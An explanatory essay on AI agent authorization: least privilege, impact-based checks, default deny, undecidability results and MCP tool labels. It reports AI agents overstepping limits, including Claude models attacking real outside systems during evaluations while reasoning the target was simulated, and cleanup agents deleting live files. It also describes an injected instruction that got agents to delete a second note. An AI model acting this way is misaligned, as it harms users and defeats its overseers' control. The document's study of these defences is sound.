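# Does Denying Unpredictable Agent Actions by Default Bring Back the Allowlist Problem of Least Privilege?

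## What is the proposal, and what is the objection to it?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job needs. A payroll program, for example, should be able to read salary records but not email. To apply the principle, someone has to specify in advance what the job needs. This is possible for most software but much harder for AI agents, which use software tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account to carry out tasks. People tend to word those tasks loosely, and the agent works out the steps along the way.

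One alternative to least privilege is a system that predicts the consequences of each action just before it runs. The system allows actions with small, reversible effects and blocks those that could do serious damage. When nobody can predict an action's consequences with much confidence, the cautious choice is to treat it as dangerous too. The objection is that the system would then allow only actions already known to be safe, which looks a lot like the list of permissions the proposal was meant to replace.

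### Least privilege and default deny

The classic statement of least privilege comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, then at MIT, who included it in 1975 among eight design principles for protecting information on shared computers. They wrote that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job, mainly because this limits the damage an accident or error can do. Fewer privileged programs also interact, so an investigator who suspects misuse of a privilege has fewer programs to audit.

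Another of the eight, which they called fail-safe defaults and credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, covers cases that nobody has decided. The system should deny access by default and identify the conditions that permit it. This rule is now usually called default deny, and the list of items it permits is an allowlist.

Saltzer and Schroeder's reason for this default applies directly to agents. In a large system, some objects won't be considered carefully enough, and it is safer to deny access to those. They added that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access it should have given, which people notice quickly (presumably because whoever it locked out complains). If a mechanism for excluding people is faulty, it tends to let someone in, which can go unnoticed for a long time in normal use.

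Saltzer and Schroeder favored denying access by default because some objects in a large system will be inadequately considered. That reasoning supports denying actions whose effects nobody can predict. But they offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and they had in mind files and programs that an administrator could patiently review one by one.

### Why an agent's permissions are hard to list

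The enumeration problem is the difficulty of listing in advance every permission or action that an open-ended task will need. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that such a list is easier to write for ordinary software. An Android app, for example, has a developer who knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions at installation, and fixed code that an analyst can read to check whether the app needs each one. An agent has no such developer or fixed code. It receives a request in ordinary language and in effect writes many small programs on the fly to satisfy it.

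In their example, a user of GitLab, a site where programmers store code and track problems, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Nobody could have stated the right permissions the day before, but they are easy to state once the user has typed the request: the agent may open that issue, write in its comment box, and do nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the permissions have to change when the agent's context already holds text written by outsiders, some of it possibly hostile. Wiping the context is secure but throws away useful work.

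The permissions an agent needs also change during a task, as new subgoals arise. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub through a common type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes two read-only tools. A token limited to that task would not allow the assistant to carry out the user's next request, to fix a broken build, because that requires changing code. Any single fixed set of permissions is too broad for some tasks or too narrow for others.

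Some researchers are more optimistic about solving this problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, a system can compute the permission set when someone assigns the work, which no company could do for each task of each human employee. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) do something similar for known services such as Gmail and Slack. Their system groups the tool calls in the agent's plan by the services' existing permission categories, then solves an optimisation problem to find the smallest set of permissions that covers the plan. They accept that rules written beforehand are rarely exhaustive for agent tasks, and their system asks the user for more permissions as plans require them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*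 (2026) goes further and defines least privilege for an agent as a scope that is set for the current task and adjusts as the task evolves.

These replies reduce the enumeration problem but do not remove it. They work best where each tool does one well-understood thing, so that naming the tool almost specifies its effect. Permission to run a script, by contrast, is a single entry on the list that covers everything a script can do.

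### Deciding by predicted impact

Impact-based authorization decides whether an action may run from its predicted consequences instead of a list of permissions. Impact means the harm an action could do, judged by its severity, its reach and whether anyone can reverse it. Researchers categorize impact slightly differently. The survey *SoK* (2025) scores an action by how confidential the data is, how irreversible the operation is and how far the damage could spread. It argues that fixing permissions beforehand is hazardous for agents because their behaviour is partly random. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) sorts actions by everyday consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, so that people without a software background can write the rules.

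The general idea is older than agents. Parkinson and colleagues trace it to a 2004 proposal for American intelligence agencies to price each access to a document in tokens, according to its risk. The timing and volume of these decisions have since changed. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that the decision should be made at each tool call, because the person who made the request, the agent that picked the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call may all be different parties.

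Companies already run checks of this kind. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a separate model reviews many of the agent's actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this model should judge an action by its real-world impact, not by the text of the command. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the reviewing model looks at the program. In one case that the check should stop, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code repository), and the agent issued a command to delete every branch on the shared server that matched a pattern. The deletion was irreversible, and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

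OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, does most of its work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an action can affect. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that when Codex tries to act outside the sandbox, a second agent weighs the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic judges actions by impact alone, since both companies' checks also consider what the user asked for. Still, some customers have used these checks to stop relying on allowlists. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Garner Health made the mode standard for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-curated command allowlists.

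All of this depends on predicting an action's impact, and some actions are unpredictable, meaning that the system cannot bound their impact with enough confidence. How often such actions come up is an empirical question, but a general-purpose agent will face some. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent, whether it will end up running a dangerous program. The proof uses an agent that first runs some harmless program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes, so a perfect predictor of danger could also determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. With limits on memory and running time, the question becomes decidable, but answering it in the worst case still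 takes far too much computation.

The proof doesn't show how many everyday scripts are like this. A three-line script that empties one named folder plainly isn't. The proof also applies only to a predictor that must always answer "safe" or "unsafe". It doesn't apply to a predictor that can answer "cannot tell", but then a designer has to decide how to handle those cases.

The cautious designs become stricter when they cannot tell what an action will do. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that can inspect a helper script before it runs, to infer whether it reads passwords, contacts an outside address or installs something that keeps running afterwards. When the forecast is uncertain, the guard moves to a stricter response instead of allowing the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades tool calls by reversibility on a five-level scale, from R0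 for calls that only read to R4 for effects such as delivering content to outsiders. Calls that the classifier does not recognise are graded R4, and the paper's implementation passes the decision on them to a human or model reviewer. The strictest version of the proposal refuses such actions without review.

### A cleanup script on a shared server

Suppose several teams compile and test their software on one build server. Its disk is nearly full and builds have started to fail, so an engineer asks an agent to free some space. In a shared folder, the agent finds a cleanup script it has never seen. The script deletes old build files, but it reads the list of folders to search from a settings file that another team maintains, and the agent's guard cannot open that file. Running the script might free fifty gigabytes, but it might also delete somebody's only copy of last month's release.

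Whether a permission list allows the script depends on how specific the list is. A list that includes "run shell commands" allows the script whatever it contains, while a list of individual commands blocks it because the script is not on the list.

Under an impact rule, the system reads the script and tries to predict what it will delete. If the system could read the settings file, it would allow the script when the file pointed only to caches that the next build recreates, and block it when the file pointed to the release folder. Because the system can't read the file, its prediction is uncertain, and a rule that blocks only predicted harm lets the script run. If the script then deletes the release, that is a missed harm, meaning a harmful action that the rule allowed.

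Default deny treats the uncertain forecast as high impact, so the script does not run. If the script was harmless, this is a false block, and the engineer still has a full disk, which causes damage of its own.

| Proposed action | List of named commands | Impact rule | Impact rule with default deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the size of each folder | Runs if someone listed the command | Runs | Runs |
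| Delete temporary files the agent made an hour ago | Runs if someone listed the command | Runs | Runs |
| Delete the release archive | Runs if someone listed the command | Blocked | Blocked |
| Run the unfamiliar cleanup script | Blocked | Runs | Blocked |

Cleanup jobs do go wrong in roughly this way. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The test environment contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes an agent testing a script that should never delete the developer's home directory. The test correctly flagged that directory as dangerous,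 but its cleanup step then deleted the directory because both steps used the same variable name.

These two anecdotes can't show how common such failures are, but they do point to a limit of the proposal. No one in either account flagged the deletion as uncertain before it ran; it looked like routine tidying. Default deny for unpredictable actions catches an action only if the system detects that its forecast is poor, so it lets through any action whose forecast is confident but wrong.

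### The objection

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Nobody can list in advance every action that an open-ended task will need.
2. Impact-based authorization is supposed to avoid that list by letting an action run when its predicted impact is low.
3. For some actions, the system cannot bound the impact with enough confidence.
4. Under default deny, the system treats those actions as high-impact and blocks them.
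5. So an action runs only if the system has positive grounds, beforehand, for counting it as low-impact.
6. A rule that lets through only what it has positively cleared, and blocks the rest, is an allowlist.
7. Therefore, denying unpredictable actions by default brings back the allowlist, and the enumeration problem with it.

Most of this describes how the rule works. The argument depends on its last step, and "brings back" could mean at least three different complaints.

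One complaint is that the rule's auto-approved set is an allowlist, even if no one wrote it down. This set contains the actions that the rule lets run without review in a given situation.

Another is that the auto-approved set takes as much work to maintain as an allowlist would. Someone has to supply the knowledge behind the predictions and keep it current. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier draws on a registry of 536 tools, each with a declared class and a rationale. When one of the two researchers re-rated a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the draft registry. They do not treat this as an error rate, but it suggests that grading tools by consequence takes judgement.

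The last complaint is that, in practice, the rule fails on the same novel actions as a list. A list of named commands blocks the cleanup script because nobody listed it, while an impact rule with default deny blocks it because the guard cannot predict what it will do. If the two always block the same actions, the engineer with the full disk has gained nothing from the change.

The three complaints can have different answers. The auto-approved set could be an allowlist but take less work to maintain than a least-privilege one, or it could take little work to maintain but still block all the same unfamiliar scripts. The complaints also need different evidence. Whether the set counts as an allowlist is largely a matter of definition, while the complaint about labour needs figures on who maintains the set and how much work that takes. The complaint about novel actions needs a comparison of what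 each rule blocks when both are applied to the same tasks.

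## Is the set of actions that pass without review an allowlist?

One objection to impact-based authorization with default deny is that the actions it approves automatically form an unwritten allowlist. Whether this is right depends on how the system predicts an action's impact.

Let a be a proposed action and c its context: the task, the current state of the files, who can see the result, and anything else the system can observe. Let U(a, c) be the system's upper estimate of the action's impact, meaning the worst outcome it still considers plausible, placed on a single scale. Let τ (tau) be the largest impact that the operator accepts without review. The auto-approved set in context c is then

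A(c) = {a : U(a, c) ≤ τ}

In words, it contains every action whose upper estimate in that context is no higher than the threshold.

A rule that uses the upper estimate already includes default deny. Suppose the system estimates a 90% chance that the cleanup script on the build server deletes only caches and a 10% chance that it deletes the release. A rule based on the most likely outcome would allow the script, but one based on the upper estimate blocks it because the release could be lost. If the system can't predict what an action does at all, U goes to the top of the scale, and the action is blocked for the same reason.

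### When the predictor is a lookup table

The objection is correct for the crudest kind of predictor. Suppose engineers run a few hundred actions in a test environment and record the worst effect of each one. U is the recorded effect for a tested action and infinite for any other action. The system then auto-approves only the tested actions whose recorded effect is at or below the threshold. These actions form a finite list fixed in advance, and everything else is blocked, so the list is an allowlist.

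Making the table longer doesn't solve the problem. Franco and Gershenson prove a formal result that resembles the enumeration problem. For the agent in their proof and any limit on input length, a finite table exists that correctly marks every input shorter than that limit as safe or unsafe. But no single algorithm can produce the correct table for every limit.

### When the predictor generalizes

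Now suppose the predictor works from the features of an action. It might give a low estimate to any deletion that affects only files the agent created in the past hour and that no other program has open. That estimate would apply even to files whose names nobody had anticipated, just as "divisible by two" identifies every even number without listing them.

An ordinary allowlist has two features that are conflated in the objection. It excludes any action that lacks positive approval, and it lists the approved actions one by one. Impact-based authorization with default deny shares the first feature, but it doesn't need a list if its predictor generalizes. The enumeration problem comes from the list. If "allowlist" means only that actions are excluded unless approved, then the auto-approved set is an allowlist, but the word no longer implies that somebody has to list every action in advance.

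Computer security moved from lists to rules of this kind well before agents. A traditional access control list records which people may use each file. Under attribute-based access control, the system instead checks attributes of the person, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment against a policy (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014). NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC*, an overview from the US standards agency, gives the example of a rule that all nurse practitioners in a cardiology department can view the records of heart patients. When a new nurse joins, the hospital assigns her job attributes and the existing rule covers her, without anyone editing the rule or the folders. With 200 nurses and 5,000 folders, a list of every pair would have a million entries, while the attribute version needs 5,200 labels and one rule.

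According to NIST, one of the main benefits of attribute-based access control is that it can cover people whom a file's owner doesn't know in advance. Decisions can also change from one request to the next as attributes change, and a risk value can be one of the attributes. Impact-based authorization is close to attribute-based access control with predicted impact as the deciding attribute.

The older approach still takes work because somebody has to attach the labels, which NIST says can come from the object's creator or from automated scanning. A hospital has records of who its cardiology nurses are, but the predictor has to infer the impact of an agent's next action because it isn't recorded anywhere.

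A set of permissions can change with context and still come from a list. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes a system in which every tool has a contract stating what it requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which authorizations it needs. The agent sees a risky tool only when the tool lies on a minimal path to the goal and the required authorizations are in place. For example, an email agent can't see the tool for sending mail until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. The tool becomes visible at the next step without anyone editing the permissions.

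But people wrote those contracts. Two annotators labelled the risk of each tool in the benchmark and gave borderline tools the higher label. A(c) changes with c, but it contains only tools that someone has already described. To avoid the enumeration problem, a predictor also has to give useful estimates for actions that nobody has labelled.

### What undecidability rules out

A critic might reply that no such predictor can be reliable. The usual support for this is Rice's theorem, which covers properties of a program's behavior, such as "deletes only cache files," rather than its text. No algorithm can decide for all programs whether they have such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

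*SoK*, the survey of mismatches between trust and authorization, applies the theorem to agents and adds a proof based on the halting problem, much like Franco and Gershenson's. It concludes that nobody can quantify an agent's risk beforehand.

Yet the survey's proposal needs a risk score before each action runs. The system divides a trust score by the risk score and compares the ratio with two thresholds. It runs the action if the ratio reaches the upper threshold, asks the user if it is between the two, and refuses if it is below the lower one. The proposal is consistent with the proof only if the conclusion about quantifying risk is too strong. The proof rules out a verifier that is right about every agent, but it still allows an estimate that is sometimes too high.

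*SoK* also argues that checking one step at a time isn't enough, because a harmless command that lists a directory may come before a destructive one. That is true, but a system that checks every action will get another chance to block the destructive command when the agent proposes it. The system can still miss harm that builds up from steps that each look harmless, such as leaking a document one sentence at a time. And Rice's theorem applies in full to a single action that runs a whole script.

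*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what remains possible. In it, a gatekeeper reads programs and must admit only those that never perform some forbidden operation. Watching a program can prove that it performs the operation, but a thousand steps without it don't prove that the next step will be safe. Pérez-Acle proves that if a rulebook never admits an unsafe program and backs each approval with evidence that a machine can check, it must leave out infinitely many safe programs.

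For any such rulebook, the proof shows how to build a harmless program that the rulebook can't approve. The program searches for its own approval by the rulebook and opens the safe if it finds it. A correct rulebook can never approve this program, because the program would then open the safe. The search therefore never succeeds, the safe stays shut, and the program is harmless but unapproved. Adding more rules doesn't help, because the same method builds another such program for the longer rulebook, about as long as the rulebook itself.

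A time limit makes the question decidable, but Pérez-Acle shows that for some programs, a checker that is always right must take about as long as running them. A checker that is faster on every program must sometimes make mistakes or decline to answer. Default deny blocks the action when the checker declines to answer, so some false blocks are unavoidable.

The theorem doesn't establish how common the hard cases are. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs built to defeat the checker, and seldom from typical ones. Agents' scripts aren't random programs, so this result doesn't give a false-block rate for agents. Still, few scripts for routine tasks, such as emptying a cache, run the checker on themselves and then do the opposite of what it predicts.

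Handwritten allowlists face the same limit. Franco and Gershenson prove that if a list of approved tools includes an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python, no algorithm can always tell whether the agent will use it to run something dangerous. Leaving the interpreter off the list blocks infinitely many harmless scripts. Undecidability therefore supports the objection's claim that some actions have effects nobody can bound, but it gives no reason to think that a predictor must turn into a list.

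Pérez-Acle's paper also contains a more hopeful theorem. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable set that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The set can include or omit any other harmless program, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. On the build server, the programs it must admit might be all scripts that explicitly name their deletion targets and delete only inside the cache folder. A guard can check this by reading the script, and this one-sentence rule covers an unlimited number of scripts.

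Someone still has to decide what the gatekeeper must admit. For open-ended tasks, this is uncomfortably close to least privilege's original requirement that someone say in advance what the agent needs. It is still an improvement, because they can describe kinds of effect and don't have to name commands.

### Novel actions and ambiguous ones

The guard could predict what the cleanup script from the build server will do if it had the contents of the settings file. Anybody with access to that file could work it out in a minute, so the problem has little to do with Rice's theorem. Much of what a guard can't predict in ordinary work is probably like this.

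Research on classifiers that may decline to answer, which goes back to 1970, has useful terms for the difference. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two reasons for a model to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the model can't determine the right answer for some inputs, for example because identical-looking inputs have different outcomes. More training data may not help, since the inputs may lack the information needed to tell the cases apart. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training data.

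The agent has never seen this particular cleanup script, but its contents are ordinary: a list of folders, a loop and a delete command. The script is ambiguous to the guard because the guard doesn't know what is in this settings file. It could find out by reading the file, but not by training on another ten thousand cleanup scripts.

An allowlist handles this case badly because an engineer who adds the script's name to it approves the script regardless of what the settings file says, including anything another team writes there later. When default deny blocks an ambiguous action, the system lacks a fact about the present situation that no list written beforehand could have supplied, so the block doesn't bring back the enumeration problem.

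Novel actions are different. Suppose the agent proposes a command from a storage tool released last week, which is not in the training data for the guard's model. One design that Hendrickx and colleagues describe puts a filter in front of the predictor to reject cases that are too far from the training examples. If the permitted distance is zero, only exact matches get through, and the system is the lookup table again. A larger distance also admits close neighbours. In this design, the auto-approved set is a collection of known cases with a margin around each one. A new kind of action is not auto-approved until the system acquires a relevant example, which may be possible without anyone listing the action.

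So the objection is strongest for novel actions, though how strong depends on what the system compares. Two scripts may share no lines but both delete only the agent's own temporary files. After seeing the first, a filter that compares text will treat the second as novel, while one that compares effects will treat it as familiar. An action's text can also look familiar when its effect is new. In the deletion that TechRadar reported, the cleanup encountered what looked like ordinary folders but led to live files. Comparing effects therefore makes sense for an impact-based system, but it has to determine a new tool's effects from sources such as documentation, source code or a trial run.

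With either kind of rejection, the designer has to choose how strict to be. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a higher confidence threshold makes the model reject more cases, and the designer has to balance these rejections against errors. But the two kinds of rejection need different fixes. If most blocks come from ambiguity, giving the guard permission to read more files may help more than any amount of past experience. If most come from novelty, the auto-approved set will lag behind new tools, much as an allowlist does. An operator could find out which cause is more common by recording the reason for each block.

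### Granting authority when the user points at something

Another reply to the objection is that least privilege never needed a list written in advance. *Aligning Security and Usability* (Yee, 2004) describes security by designation, in which a program starts with almost no authority and receives more when the user points at something for it to use. For example, someone who attaches a file to an email has already shown which file the recipient may read, so a permission prompt would add nothing.

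Yee applies the idea to opening files. On the desktop systems of the time, a program could open any of the user's files. Yee proposes letting the program open only its own files and some scratch space. When the user picks a document in the usual dialog box, the operating system gives the program access to that one document. The user opens files the same way as before, and nobody has to write a detailed policy beforehand.

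Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012), in *User-Driven Access Control*, extended the approach to cameras, location and other resources. In their prototype, an app that takes pictures displays a camera button that the system controls. Pressing it gives the app one picture and no further access. Access is harder to limit this narrowly when it doesn't coincide with something the user does, but happens later, on a schedule or whenever the app's code requests it. For phones this was a small problem, because only 5% of the popular Android apps they studied needed permanent access to such resources.

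Designation also works for agents when the user names the object. If a user asks for a comment on issue 745, a system can grant access to that issue and nothing else. But the engineer who asks an agent to free some disk space hasn't named any file. For such cases, Yee advises asking how someone specified the action and tracing it back to its origin. Here the origin is the agent, which found the script while looking around a shared folder.

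Yee had already noticed this exception. Disk utilities and search tools need the whole disk, and picking out every file would be impractical for a user. Yee suggested letting users install such programs in a special folder, which would give the programs access to everything. This is the kind of broad standing permission that least privilege was meant to avoid.

An agent also sits between the user's request and the tool that carries it out. Surapani and colleagues point out that this brings back the "confused deputy" problem, in which an intermediary acts with authority that the requester may not have had for that operation. If an agent's choice of a file counted as designation, anyone who could influence the agent, for instance through the text of a web page, could designate files too.

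There are ways to keep part of the idea. The engineer could specify a cache folder and let the agent choose freely inside it. In Iyer and Babu's system, the authorizations that unlock a risky tool can come only from trusted steps, such as a confirmation by the user or a check against verified records, not from the text of an email. In their tests, this stopped injected instructions from triggering the locked tools, but the defence failed when they let injected text forge the authorizations. Even when it works, it doesn't catch wrong details in calls to properly unlocked tools.

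The reply is therefore better as a correction to the objection's opening premise than as an answer to the objection. Least privilege doesn't always need a list, but without one, somebody with authority must pick the object to be accessed. People using phone apps make such choices often, but few are made while an agent works alone for hours. Between those choices, the system must rely on a standing permission, a prediction or a reviewer.

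### Predictions that are confident and wrong

Default deny applies only to actions that the system knows it can't predict, so it doesn't catch forecasts that are confident but wrong, as the two botched cleanups suggested. If the system has misread the context, U(a, c) can be small and the action passes.

Something close to this happened during cybersecurity tests at Anthropic, when Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems in four incidents. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. When Anthropic described three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. Its September 2026 assessment of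 all four incidents concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had also been reckless.

The clearest misjudgment was by Claude Mythos 5. Investigators showed the outputs it had received from its tools, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the remaining 27% it didn't consider the question. The model could still read the evidence, but its long run of earlier actions had biased its interpretation.

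When the investigators replayed part of the incident and asked how likely the target was to be real, the model answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1–2% or less.

Whether an upper estimate includes an unlikely harm depends on how much of the probability the estimate has to cover. An estimate that covers 95% leaves out a harm with a 5% chance, while one that covers 99% includes the harm even if its chance is only 2%. But no cut-off is safe if the forecaster lowers its figure when someone challenges it.

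Bad prediction was only part of the problem in the Mythos 5 case. In some replays, investigators added evidence that the environment was real. At one point in the transcript, this evidence raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet made it abandon its original route. A better forecast in the agent's own reasoning would not have been enough, which is a reason to have something other than the agent make the prediction and enforce the result.

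A separate predictor can make the same mistake if it relies on the agent's description of the situation. Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents. One kind, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. The check in Claude Code's auto mode would have stopped two of the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth.

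Another of the models, Claude Opus 4.7, was instead wrong about what it had permission to attack. It recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. Since the model knew the target was real, an impact rule could have blocked the attack.

Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe as these four, which came from tests where the models were supposed to attack something and ran without their usual safeguards. But a stricter default for uncertain actions would have made little difference to a model that had reasoned away its uncertainty. An allowlist that permitted network connections only to the test machines would have worked whatever the model concluded, so in this case it would have been safer than relying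 on a prediction of what an action would do. Anthropic thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

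## What has happened when software treats unknown effects as dangerous?

Two widely used systems already treat unknown software as dangerous. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, treats a tool as destructive unless it is labelled otherwise. Smart App Control, a Windows 11 feature, blocks programs it can't recognise as safe. Neither is a full impact-based system, because MCP's labels describe a tool rather than a particular action, and Smart App Control assesses whether a program is trustworthy rather than what it will do in a given situation. But both have a default for unknown cases, and there is now some evidence of how those defaults have worked.

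### The four MCP labels

In MCP, a server offers tools, such as one for reading a file or one for deleting a record. The host, the application in which the user works with the agent, forwards the agent's tool calls to the server. Since March 2025, server developers have been able to attach four labels, called annotations, to each tool. If a developer leaves a label out, the specification's default applies.

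| Label | What it states about the tool | Default if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | It changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties | Yes |

By default, the Model Context Protocol treats an unlabelled tool as one that may destroy data and contact outsiders. In a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, its maintainers describe these defaults as deliberately cautious. They kept the labels optional so that servers would be easy to write. As a result, many servers omit them, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

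ChatGPT's developer mode is one host that does apply them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, it treats any tool without a read-only label as one that writes data, and by default it asks the user to confirm calls to such tools. In *My MCP Tools Were Showing as Write Tools in ChatGPT Dev Mode*, Taylor describes building tools that only fetched articles from a website. ChatGPT listed every one as a write tool until Taylor added two labels to each.

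Those tools were easy to predict. Their author knew exactly what they did but hadn't recorded it where ChatGPT checks. A default that treats unknown effects as dangerous can't distinguish unlabelled tools from tools that nobody understands.

A label's reliability also depends on who wrote it. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files, so hosts following the specification distrust labels unless they trust the server. During the design discussions, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a label that it can't trust. The compromise was to call every label a hint and let each host decide how much weight to give it. Before a host can safely skip a confirmation because of a label, somebody therefore has to decide which servers to trust, which creates another allowlist, though a much shorter one than a list of tools. The maintainers say most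 hosts build this list without asking the user, by treating the decision to install a server as a sign of trust.

The labels also ignore context. A tool for deleting files has the same label whether the agent uses it on its own temporary files or on the release archive. In the notation used earlier, the upper estimate U(a, c) doesn't depend on c, so each tool has one fixed estimate. The maintainers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a tool that searches email is neither safe nor dangerous on its own because the risk depends on what other tools the agent has. A working group is considering whether servers or hosts should evaluate some labels when a tool is used.

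### How many tools have labels

Researchers have counted the labels several times, with very different results. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from the official registry, all of them JavaScript packages that run on the user's machine. Afsar tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying passwords. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, and 58.8% of those had no labels. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the figure was 41.5%.

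The servers in the random sample had labels on either all their tools (72 servers) or none (122 servers). It seems likely that most of the authors without labels never adopted them. If they had left out labels because particular tools were hard to classify, we would expect many servers to be missing only a few.

For *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) queried every remote server in the registry in July 2026, and 4,838 of them returned a total of 98,291 tools. Of these tools, 26.0% had no labels, less than half of Afsar's figure.

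About two-thirds of the gap comes from a single publisher, which accounts for 45% of the tools in the census and sets all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, the unlabelled share rises to 47.2%. The publisher seems to use a template. One combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat, open to outside parties) appears on 39.9% of all tools in the census but only 7.3% of those from other publishers. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a label is weak evidence that anyone chose it. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the samples, since Afsar tested local packages and the census covered remote services. Labels were rarer still in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), where only 325 of the 1,856 tools examined, or about 18%, had any.

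In the census, only 12.9% of the tools had a destructiveness label that applied to them, and only 3.1% were labeled destructive. The effects of the other 87% were not all unknown. Destructiveness only matters for tools that can change something, and 52.8% of the tools had a destructiveness label that was redundant because they were also marked read-only.

A better measure for default deny is the share of tools that a strict host could allow based on their labels. Read-only tools and those marked non-destructive together make up at least 62% of the census, but only about 34% if the dominant publisher is excluded. So even a host that accepted every label would have to ask about roughly a third to two-thirds of the tools. The census did not involve calling the tools to check whether their labels were true.

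### What hosts do with unlabelled tools

The cautious defaults protect a user only if some software acts on them. In *When Neither Side Confirms* (November 2026), Yao, Yang and colleagues investigated whether any does. A user can get the chance to stop a destructive call if the host asks before forwarding it, or if the server sends back a question for the host to show the user. Some hosts can't show such questions, and the specification has no rule for whether the server should then go ahead or refuse.

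This makes it easy for each side to rely on the other. The developers of a server for QGIS, a mapping program, turned its confirmation step off by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves," but most of the hosts in the study don't gate those calls.

To study servers, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry. A simple program picked out tools that looked destructive, for example because their names contained "delete" or "send". Two AI models independently read the code of 366 of these tools, and a third settled their disagreements. The models classed 269 as destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send a message, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two people checked a sample of 60 tools. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, they thought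 the action was reversible or harmless.

For the host side, the researchers chose 41 popular open-source projects, of which 25 were applications, such as coding assistants and chat programs, and 16 were toolkits for building agents. An AI agent traced how each one handles an ordinary tool call straight after installation. A second agent repeated the work for 20 of them and got the same results.

Of the 41 hosts, 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 toolkits. Seven require approval before ordinary calls, though one of them, the code editor VS Code, skips this step for tools labelled read-only. One host leaves the decision to an AI model, and one, the command-line version of Codex, bases it on the tools' labels. In the other 39, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing.

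The researchers also tested what can happen when nobody asks, by giving agents a routine request to delete one note and hiding an instruction to delete a second in text the agents would read. Four of the five inexpensive models they tried deleted the second note in 479 of 960 runs. On a server that only labelled its delete tool as destructive, every attempt succeeded. Other versions required the call to include a confirmation flag, but the models usually set it themselves.

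Yao and colleagues then paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host and calculated what would happen under different rules. These are the results for the 25 applications:

| Rule | Destructive pairings that run without approval | Destructive pairings refused | Pairings with a harmless flagged tool in which the user is asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
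| Every host shows servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
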